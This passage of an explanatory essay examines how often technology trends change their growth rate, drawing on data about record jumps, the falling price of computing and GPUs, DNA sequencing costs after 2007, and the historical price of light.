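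The choice of trend can also make a jump look smaller or hide it. The Eiffel Tower is about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one standing at the time, because the second series already had a faster recent trend. In the light data, an arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash of 1943 both far exceeded the old trend, so AI Impacts started a new one. Compared with that steeper trend, the first lasers were less than ten years ahead.

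Selection bias probably strengthens the association further. People remember the printing press and the jet engine because so much progress followed, and they are less likely to suggest jumps that led to little further progress. The sample does include a few of those. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, raised the altitude record to 42,300 metres in 1918, 227 years ahead of the trend, but the next record in AI Impacts' list came 24 years later. The *Great Eastern* did not start a run of ever larger ships either.

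There is still reason to expect a real link between jumps and changes in growth rate in some cases, because both can happen when a technology that is already improving faster takes over a record. Aircraft were improving faster than ships for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped, and it then followed the steeper trend of aircraft. In such cases, a forecaster could predict the change by watching the newer technology before it takes the lead.

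In later unpublished work, however, researchers from the same group tentatively concluded that a large advance has no effect on the percentage rate of later progress. They compared a model in which new products scatter around a fixed trend with one in which advances of random size arrive at random times and accumulate. Their data were limited and probably incomplete, and they did no rigorous statistics.

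This result does not directly contradict Grace's, because neither model includes a lasting change in growth rate, and the comparison mainly tests whether the lead from an advance persists. The trends were also mostly steady exponentials, with few changes in growth rate that jumps could help predict. This sample could therefore hide a link between jumps and changes in growth rate, while Grace's could exaggerate it. Lucky records that stand for years could also hide the link.

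A much larger sample shows what happens in the first few years after an advance. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. They counted an improvement of more than about 26% from one observation to the next as a substantial advance. When they grouped consecutive advances into runs, 77.8% of the runs lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up 79.3% of the total on average, compared with a third under perfectly steady growth.

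Some of that concentration arises because every period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. The figures also do not compare growth before and after an advance, so they cannot rule out a modest, lasting change in the growth rate. They do show that growth rarely continues at the first year's pace. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Adding data on product mix and competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts based on each capability's own history.

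### Steadiness in broader samples

Technologies chosen for other reasons look like they have steadier trends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the costs of 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They chose technologies mainly because data existed. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and tested whether past growth rates predicted later ones.

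For each technology, they went back to every possible date and pretended not to know what came next. They averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, extended that rate up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts. Their basic model assumes a constant growth rate plus random shocks that accumulate. With *m* yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error after *τ* years, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

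(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the *τ*²/*m* term from misjudging the growth rate. If growth rates often changed permanently, errors would tend to grow faster with time than the formula predicts. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks in successive years to be somewhat correlated, the model fitted the actual errors well. They conclude that trends sometimes break, but the breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

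However, the test could miss moderate changes in the growth rate. When a forecast is based on only five yearly changes, error in the estimated growth rate accounts for four fifths of the expected squared forecast error 20 years ahead, even if the true rate never changes. Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. In the relationship Farmer and Lafond fitted, a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year also has yearly shocks of about 10%. Its average rates in two successive five-year periods would typically differ by about six percentage points by chance alone. The test could therefore easily miss a lasting change from 10% to 15% a year, though not an eightfold change like the one in airspeed.

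The sample is biased toward chemicals and basic materials, which make up about three quarters of the 53 technologies, and many series have only 15 or 20 points. It also includes only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, which could exclude a technology that improved for a while and then stalled. One of the 13 excluded cases is nuclear electricity in the United States, whose cost generally rose by a factor of two or three.

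Technology trends still depart from forecasts when progress is measured against production instead of time. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with ones that assume steady progress over time. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

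Related trends also tend to break at around the same time. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) applies the Bai-Perron method to patents and finds breaks around 2010 and 2011 in most classes of AI and AI-enhanced robots. Patents for traditional robots broke earlier in several fields, including mechanical engineering in 1991. Patents measure inventive activity, which can surge without the technology improving any faster. But if breaks in performance trends cluster in the same way, counting each one separately will make breaks seem more common than they are.

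### A rough base rate

Fifteen of the 38 trends (39%) changed their growth rate, but the periods over which they were observed range from a few years to many thousands. A forecaster needs the chance of a change in a given decade, and there are two ways to estimate it roughly.

The first estimate uses AI Impacts' count of 14 clear jumps equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, or about 0.001 jumps per trend per year. If sharp changes in growth rate are about as common, a trend has about a 1% chance of one per decade. That may be too low for modern technologies, because the average includes long periods with few data and most of the jumps happened after 1800. However, the selection of abrupt trends biases the estimate upward.

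The second estimate uses the 53 cost series, which contain about a thousand years of data in total. Farmer and Lafond mention "several clear examples" of changed trends in their data, but don't give a number. Five changes would mean a rate of about 5% per decade, and ten would mean about 10%. This estimate includes smaller changes than the dramatic ones in the table, but still misses those hidden by noise.

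A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a sharp change in growth rate is therefore a few percent per decade, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The data do not support separate figures for speedups and slowdowns. A jump probably raises the chance of faster growth, but nobody has measured by how much.

Applying any such base rate assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on Grace's work to argue that a large jump in AI progress is relatively unlikely. It also warns that a big enough paradigm shift could bring a new set of problems and "a qualitatively different rate of progress".

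If a trend has a 5% chance per decade of changing its growth rate, the chance of at least one change over a century is about 40%. Farmer and Lafond note that computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and suggest that a steady exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less.

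## When has the price of computing fallen faster or slower?

Most of the speed-up in computing progress came in the 1940s, when electronics replaced moving parts. The price of computing had barely fallen for decades, but it then began to halve every year and a half. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) traced this change by comparing 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006.

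### One unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines could only add, so he rated them mostly by addition time. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. For computers built between the war and about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that combines memory, the length of the numbers handled, and the time needed for calculation, input and output. He rated later machines with benchmark programs that do things like compress files or play chess.

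Small errors could accumulate when so many measures are linked. As a check, Nordhaus had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications and compared its speed directly with hand calculation. The computer was 470 billion times as fast, compared with 410 billion times on the linked scale. This supports the estimate of the total gain but not of its timing, because an overestimate in one era could cancel an underestimate in another.

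The study calculates cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs. It then adjusts the result for inflation or divides it by wages. A million seconds (278 hours) of hand calculation cost nearly $500 in 2006 prices, and by 2006 a computer could do the same work for about six billionths of a cent. Between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold and the inflation-adjusted cost fell by a factor of 7 trillion. The cost fell even more relative to wages, by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices.

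### The bend of the 1940s

Nordhaus fitted a line that could change slope in 1945 and every ten years after that. The rates below are logarithmic.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years |
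| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The slope ratio in 1945 is about 75, but this estimate is unreliable because the prewar rate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if the true prewar rate was 2.6% a year, the top of its 95% range, the slope ratio would be about 17. A separate test put the break in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

It is harder to tell whether there was also a jump, because the fitted line has to be continuous and would show any jump as faster growth afterwards. The medians for each period give a rough answer. The median cost of a million units of computing fell by a factor of 3.6, from $92 in 1900–39 to $26 in the 1940s. At the postwar pace, a fall of that size takes less than three years, so the faster decline alone could explain it. Estimates of how fast the early machines were also differ by up to a factor of three. However, the median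 machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as its predecessors, a gain that would have taken almost ten years even at the pace of the following decade. Most likely, speed jumped and then kept rising quickly, while cost mainly began to fall faster, because the first electronic machines were very fast and very expensive.

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2006) also tracks what computers do rather than any one kind of device. Magee (2007) says the approach measures technical capability, not how widely people use a technology. Koh and Magee found that progress continued fairly steadily as one device replaced another. In the postwar part of Nordhaus's series, costs likewise kept falling fast as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to microprocessors. The switch from mechanical to electronic machines was the exception, and a single rate fitted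 to the whole century would hide it by averaging the slow years with the fast ones.

The other statistically clear change in the table is the speedup of 1985. It followed an unusually slow decade, and the slow and fast periods together average 48% a year, close to the rate just after the war. Nordhaus found no explanation for the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Part of the later rebound may come from the sample. The median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the median machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had displaced larger ones, and the measure of speed changed at around the same time. Still, costs were falling at 61% a year as late as 1995–2006, so some of the speedup seems to have lasted.

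### Why electronics kept improving

A mechanical calculator must start and stop gears and levers at every step, and their mass limits its speed. The median machine of 1900–39 completed less than one cycle per second. An electronic switch controls a current without moving any parts, and the median machine of the 1940s ran at 25,000 cycles per second.

That change alone would have produced a one-time jump. The growth rate stayed higher because engineers could keep making electronic switches smaller, especially once they could print many transistors at once on a piece of silicon. The cost of processing the silicon depends mostly on its area, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area nearly halves the cost of each. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, a doubling about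 every two years.

This regularity is known as *Moore's law*, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. In 1965 he noticed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year, and he later lowered the pace he expected. Moore's law cannot explain the bend of the 1940s, because by 1965 costs had already been falling at nearly the same rate for twenty years.

Smaller transistors were also faster, and for decades they did not make chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern *Dennard scaling*. If a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage it runs on, by a factor of *κ*, then *κ*² times as many transistors fit on the chip, and each can switch *κ* times as often. The energy each switch uses is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor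 of *κ* and the square of the voltage by *κ*², so each switch uses 1/*κ*³ as much energy. This offsets the *κ*³ times as many switches per second. With *κ* = 1.4, the new chip does about 2.7 times as many operations on the same power.

By the mid-2000s, current leakage kept designers from lowering the voltage much further. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as the voltage needed to turn it on falls. At constant voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *κ*, so a chip that is both denser and faster overheats. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

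Under Dennard scaling, the logarithm of operations per second rose by 3 ln *κ* with each generation of chips. Without faster clocks, it rises by 2 ln *κ*, or two thirds as fast. Even that takes *κ* times as much power, because each generation has *κ*² times as many transistors and each transistor uses 1/*κ* as much power. If total power has to stay constant, the logarithm rises by only ln *κ*, or one third as fast. These ratios assume that new generations arrive as often as before and that software can use all the processors.

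### Slower per dollar, but not per chip

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, just as this slowdown began. Most later figures are for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and now run most AI systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites growth in GPU performance per dollar of about 30% a year. That is 26% in logarithmic terms, less than half the rate of 1995–2006. At this rate the cost of an operation halves every 2.6 years, compared with every 1.1 years in 1995–2006.

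The comparison is loose because GPU figures usually give a chip's theoretical peak speed, while Nordhaus rated whole computers on actual tasks. The data therefore support a slowdown of roughly this size but are not enough to date it precisely.

Whether progress has slowed depends on whether speed is measured per chip, per dollar or per watt. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, released for data centres from 2007 to 2025. The speed of each year's best chip, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, grew by 69% a year. That is only slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling was at its height. But the launch prices of these top chips rose by 23% a year and their power consumption went from 171 watts to 1,100, so speed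 per dollar and per watt grew more slowly than speed per chip.

### How precision changes the slope

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less exact, but the circuits can be smaller, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. AI models work well with less exact numbers, so chipmakers have moved to lower and lower precision. If every operation is counted equally, the trend will include this change as progress.

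In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on data-centre GPUs. The price of computing power fell by 30% a year at a fixed 16 bits, and by 41% a year at the lowest precision each chip supports. A 30% fall in price is a 43% rise in performance per dollar, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 30% growth above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it handles, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits shows no improvement. The table gives all the figures in the same form.

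| Measure | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, on chips with few 64-bit units (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 5% | 14 years |
| 32-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 31% | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit (Zheng and colleagues) | 43% | 1.9 years |
| Lowest precision available (Zheng and colleagues) | 69% | 1.3 years |
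| All AI chips sold in 2023–25, adjusted for bits (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |

The faster of the two rates from Zheng and colleagues adds about one extra doubling every four years. Lower precision can account for the whole difference, because Nvidia's chips gained hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for 4-bit numbers in 2024, which is two halvings in eight years. Precision can halve only twice more before it reaches 1 bit, so the faster rate is temporary. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their estimates partly because they consider it implausible that it could continue.

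Specialised circuits have a similar effect. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one step. This kind of multiplication is the main operation in AI. Together with the 16-bit hardware of the year before, Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. This was a one-time gain, but a straight line fitted from 2007 to 2025 spreads it over the whole period. A factor of ten over eighteen years adds about 13 percentage points of logarithmic growth a year, around a quarter of the measured growth in 16-bit speed. Meanwhile Nvidia's top chips have kept getting faster for AI, but their 64-bit speed, which matters to scientists who need that precision, peaked in 2022 and has since fallen.

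All these figures use purchase prices, which, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes, leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Including electricity would probably not change the slope much, since Zheng and colleagues found that the energy needed for a 16-bit operation fell by about 31% a year, nearly the same rate as the price.

In the purchases that Epoch AI tracked, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then about doubled each year. Growth sped up because buyers switched to a single new generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell, which went from a fifth of spending at the end of 2024 to about four fifths a year later. The first Blackwell chips offered almost twice the performance per dollar of the ones they replaced. Because buyers took a year to switch, this one-time jump in the best available product temporarily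 raised the growth rate for the average purchase. The longer record shows no lasting change. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and in 2026 memory became scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects memory to make up about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

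The shortage appears in rents but not in Epoch AI's price-performance series, which ends in 2025 and gives most chips a single price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many in the industry had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose partly because memory made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their plans, and partly because demand for AI was growing quickly. A different index, in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), suggests that rents were still high in October 2026.

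Nvidia is also raising some purchase prices by more than 15%. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), and *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) links them to the cost of memory. At a growth rate of 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress, and the 38% rise in H100 rents cancels about ten.

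So far this looks like a one-time jump. If the growth rate had changed, prices would keep rising relative to the old trend year after year, and one year of data cannot rule that out. Memory could also slow the fall in computing prices more gradually. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year and memory speed per dollar by 8%, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If that share keeps growing, the cost of a whole chip will increasingly follow memory's slower trend, even after the shortage ends.

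### How many bends?

Since 1850, the rate at which computing gets cheaper has clearly changed only once, in the 1940s. The speedup of the 1980s and the slowdown after the mid-2000s are less certain, and the slowdown nearly disappears if one measures speed per chip instead of per dollar. One change in 175 years is a rate of about 6% per decade, and counting all three gives about 17%. Both rates are above the few percent per decade suggested by broader samples of technologies, but computing is hardly typical. People study its history so closely because its growth rate once rose so much.

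## Why did DNA sequencing costs fall faster than Moore's law after 2007?

DNA sequencing is the best-known case of a technology that improved faster than computer chips. Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its chemical units, called bases. A human genome has about three billion of them. Sequencing one genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that fall came in the four years after October 2007.

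### What the figures count

The figures come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency that funds large sequencing centres and collected regular reports on their output and spending. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overhead, initial data processing, and the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality checks, the development of new methods, computer equipment, and the work of assembling and interpreting the sequence. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation of a few percent a year makes little difference to a trend this steep.

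NHGRI calculated the cost per genome from the cost of sequencing a million bases. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the centres reported this cost across all their projects, and that until 2009 most of the DNA they sequenced was not human. NHGRI multiplied the cost by 3,000, the approximate size of a human genome in millions of bases, and then by the *coverage*, the average number of times a machine must read each base to give a reliable result. It assumed a coverage of 6 for the machines in use until 2007 and 30 for nearly all later ones, because their reads are shorter. In April 2008 a million bases cost $15.03, so a genome cost $15.03 × 3,000 × 30, or about $1.35 million.

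Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand print the whole series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. It falls into three phases.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 22% | 33 months |

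A cost that halves every two years, the pace NHGRI uses for Moore's law, falls by 29% a year. Sequencing was therefore slightly ahead of Moore's law before 2007, far ahead of it for the next four years, and behind it afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the rate of decline rose to 4.0 times its previous value in 2007 and fell to 0.15 times its previous value in 2011. The slowdown in 2011 was more gradual than the table suggests. Costs fell 13-fold during 2008, fivefold during 2009, and between two- and threefold in each of the next two years.

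### Reading millions of fragments at once

The machines of that time could not read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read each fragment, and used a computer to put the reads back in order.

Until 2007, NHGRI's centres used a method that Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. A technician makes many copies of one DNA fragment and mixes in altered bases, which end a copy wherever they join it. This gives partial copies of every length, each with a dye that identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube, shortest first, and a detector reads the colours in order. Each tube reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time. A typical machine had 96 tubes, so one run produced about 50,000 bases.

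Next-generation machines read millions of DNA fragments at the same time. In the design that came to dominate, sold by Illumina, the fragments stick to a glass surface and the machine copies each one into a small cluster. It then washes chemicals over the surface, adding one coloured base to every fragment, and photographs all the clusters. It repeats this for each base, so a read of 100 bases takes 100 rounds. The reads are short, but each wash and photograph covers millions of fragments.

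The cost per base is roughly the cost of a run divided by the number of bases read, which is the number of clusters times the length of each read. Fitting twice as many clusters on the surface nearly halves the cost per base, as with transistors on a chip. The move from tubes to surfaces could by itself have produced a one-time jump, but costs kept falling quickly because manufacturers kept packing clusters more densely and lengthening the reads, which at first covered only about 35 bases.

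The centres' cumulative output rose 870-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, even though NHGRI's yearly spending on them fell from about $124 million to $110 million.

### The switch of January 2008

Next-generation machines appeared in 2005, according to Illumina (2025), and Worth, a business magazine, reports that several competing designs were in development or entering the market by 2006. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the faster fall in costs to about 2006–07. However, NHGRI's series contains only Sanger costs up to October 2007 and only next-generation costs from January 2008. The series therefore omits the new machines' early progress until the switch, when all of it appears at once. Similarly, aircraft's early progress was missing from the transatlantic speed record until they entered it.

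Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost per genome fell only about fivefold, because the required coverage rose from 6 to 30 reads per base. An average across all the machines in use would probably have turned downward earlier and more gently.

Part of the apparent fall in cost also came from accepting a less complete genome. From January 2008, the figures are based on comparing reads with an existing human genome, which takes less coverage than assembling a new one. Short reads miss many large rearrangements of DNA. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that a high-quality genome made from long reads still costs around $20,000.

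The switch from Sanger to next-generation machines explains less than half of the speedup. From April 2008 to October 2011, when all the data came from next-generation machines, costs fell by 77% a year, about 3.5 times the earlier rate on a log scale. Sequencing moved 3.4 years ahead of the Sanger trend in the half-year around the switch, and gained another 8.6 years on it over the next three and a half years.

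### Jump, lasting bend or temporary bend?

In 2009, a forecaster could have read the same data as a one-time jump, a lasting change in the rate of decline, or a temporary change in that rate. The table projects later costs under each reading, using the average rates from the first two phases.

| Assumption | October 2011 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanger trend continues unchanged | $1.3 million | $14,400 |
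| Jump by April 2008, then the Sanger rate | $305,000 | $3,400 |
| Lasting bend from October 2007 | $7,743 | about a hundredth of a cent |
| Temporary bend until October 2011, then the Sanger rate | $7,743 | $85 |
| Actual cost | $7,743 | $525 |

A jump alone cannot explain the cost in 2011, which was 39 times lower than a jump predicts. A lasting bend, with costs continuing to fall at the 2007–11 pace, predicts a 2022 cost that is too low by a factor of several million. At that pace, a genome would have cost $1,000 by about the end of 2012, but NHGRI first recorded a cost below that in February 2019. A temporary bend, with costs returning to their Sanger-era pace of decline after 2011, fits best. Its predicted cost for 2022 is still too low by a factor of six, because costs after 2011 fell more slowly than in the Sanger years.

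Because of that slower fall, sequencing has lost some of its lead over the Sanger trend. The logarithm of the cost fell by 0.426 a year in the Sanger period and by 9.52 in total between October 2007 and May 2022. At the Sanger rate, that total fall would have taken 22.4 years instead of 14.6, so sequencing was 7.8 years ahead of the trend in May 2022, down from 12 years in October 2011. If costs keep falling at the pace of 2011–22, they will be back on the Sanger trend in the early 2040s.

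The size of the lead depends on which Sanger years define the old trend. Costs fell by 41% a year until October 2004 and by 27% a year from then until the switch. Extending the faster rate gives a lead of about 3 years in 2022, and extending the slower one gives about 15. The temporary bend also fits much better with the slower rate, where it implies a cost of about $270 in 2022, half the actual figure.

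During the slow phase, the cost dropped suddenly from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July, after Illumina released a system called the HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the drop to running many instruments in parallel, with largely unchanged chemistry. It equaled about six years of progress at the 2011–15 rate, but only about two and a half at the Sanger rate. NHGRI wrote in a fact sheet from around the time of the drop that innovation in sequencing "does not appear to be slowing", but costs then fell by only about 12% a year until 2022.

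The last two points in the series, for February and May 2022, are weak evidence. They show the same cost and the same output, which was only about 23 human genomes each time. But the cost had already reached $512 in November 2020, when the centres were still sequencing on a large scale, so the evidence for the slowdown does not depend on those two points.

### Why the fall slowed

A lack of competition may have kept costs high. Illumina's machines soon did most of the centres' sequencing, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two early rivals, 454 and SOLiD. A laboratory's spending on a genome includes the supplier's profit, so NHGRI's costs could stay high even if Illumina's own costs were falling. Costs dropped suddenly in 2015 with nearly the same chemistry, which suggests that Illumina could have charged less before then. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission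 sued to stop Illumina from buying Pacific Biosciences, which makes long-read machines, alleging that Illumina was trying to protect a monopoly. The companies abandoned the deal.

However, a high profit margin raises a price but doesn't slow its fall unless the margin keeps growing. If underlying costs had returned to the average Sanger rate of decline after 2011, the ratio of price to cost would have had to grow sixfold by 2022 to explain all of the slower fall in prices, which is hard to believe. If costs had returned to the slower 2004–07 rate, the ratio would only have had to double, which is possible. Weak competition could also have slowed the technology itself by giving Illumina less reason to develop cheaper machines, but the cost series doesn't distinguish this effect from ordinary technical limits. For example, DNA clusters have to stay far enough apart for the camera to tell them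 apart, and some costs, such as preparing each sample, don't shrink when the clusters get denser.

Laboratories still wanted more sequence, and the centres' cumulative output rose another 40-fold between October 2011 and May 2022. But demand for an even lower price may have weakened. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect that the difficulty of combining data from many sources, more than the cost of sequencing, will increasingly limit research on common diseases. Illumina says it has moved away from a strategy centred on the cost per billion bases.

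Most of the bend in the cost trend disappears under Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output instead of time. For each doubling of the centres' cumulative output, the cost per genome fell by about 40% before October 2007, 50% during the steep fall and 40% afterwards. This is because that output doubled every five months during the steep fall and every two years in the slow phase. The pattern does not prove that production caused the fall. If a centre has a fixed budget, halving the cost doubles its output, so cost and output would move together even if the centres learned nothing from sequencing more. The centres were also only part of a growing world market.

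### Prices in 2025 and 2026

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it, because laboratories now use many kinds of machine for different purposes. Most newer figures are suppliers' advertised prices. Illumina put the price of a genome at around $200 in August 2025, the same figure the trade publication Front Line Genomics gives for 2024. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a benchtop machine for $100 genomes, according to Future Timeline (2026). In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome.

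A drop from a measured cost of $525 to an advertised price of $60 in under four and a half years would be 39% a year, slightly faster than in the Sanger period. But NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they include and that a price can be higher or lower than the cost, so it is safer to compare each company's price with its own earlier one. Illumina's price fell from $1,000 in 2015 to $200 in 2025, or 15% a year. Ultima's advertised price has fallen by about 11% a year since it first promised a $100 genome in 2022. Both rates are slower than the 22% a year that NHGRI measured after 2011.

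Customers can pay far more than these prices. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling a genome sequenced to clinical standards for $599, ten times Ultima's figure. A service like this also has to collect samples, check the results and explain them to customers, which would cost money even if sequencing were free.

The machines have continued to improve. Ultima's UG 100 can sequence more than 30,000 genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, according to *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc). Eight UG 100s could produce more sequence in a year than NHGRI's centres did from 2001 to 2022. Illumina also faces more competition. In September 2026 the Spanish genome centre CNAG installed a new sequencer from the Swiss company Roche that can analyse a genome in four hours (CNAG, 2026).

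If full laboratory costs had kept falling at the 2011–22 rate, a genome would have cost about $170 in October 2026. A return to the Sanger rate would have brought it to about $80. A laboratory that pays Illumina's $200 has therefore seen no speedup, while one that pays Ultima's $60 might have, depending on what it also spends on staff, equipment and preparation. Until someone measures full laboratory costs again, there is no good evidence that they are falling faster.

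## How did new energy sources change the falling price of light?

Records of the price of artificial light go back much further than those for computing or sequencing. Over that time, people switched their main source of light from animal fat to coal gas and kerosene, and then to electricity. Light from a new source usually cost nearly as much as light from the old one at first, or even more, but its price then fell much faster. As a result, the average price of light has fallen much faster since about 1800 than before, with no clear jump when people switched sources.

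### Pricing light instead of lamps

Nordhaus studied the price of light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), a decade before his work on computing. Lamps and candles are hard to compare directly, so he compared the price of the light they produced, measured in lumen-hours. A lumen measures light as the human eye perceives it, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens and a 100-watt incandescent bulb about 1,600, so the bulb produces as much light in an hour as the candle does in five days.

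William Nordhaus measured the oldest light sources himself. According to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood beside a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists the results in lumens per watt. The open fire gave 0.002, the sesame lamp 0.06, a candle of whale wax 0.10 and an early gas lamp 0.25. An electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, one of 1990 gave 14, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave 68.

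Lighting efficiency rose by 0.04% a year from the lamps of Babylon to the candles of the early nineteenth century, and by 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992, according to figures that AIER, an American economics institute, quotes from the study. The later rate is nearly 90 times the earlier one. Nordhaus told NPR reporters Kestenbaum and Goldstein that the change of pace around 1800 is easy to see in lighting.

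He also worked out the labour price of light, which is how long people had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours. It was 58 hours in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. In logarithmic terms, the labour price fell by 3.2% a year in the nineteenth century and 8.2% a year after 1900. Part of this fall comes from rising wages, so it overstates the progress in lighting itself.

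Ordinary price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light. Suppose gas provides the same light as candles at three quarters of the price. A statistician who tracks the price of candles and later switches to gas records how each price changed, but not the quarter that people saved by switching. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) explain in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that the US consumer price index worked much like this. When a new item replaced an old one, the index treated the whole difference in price as a difference in quality. The index also added new kinds of product late, often after their steepest price falls. It added the video recorder in 1987, about ten years after it began to sell in volume.

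An index of fuel prices is similarly flawed because it leaves out lamp efficiency. Nordhaus found that over two centuries, the price of light fell 3.6% a year faster than such an index, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 900.

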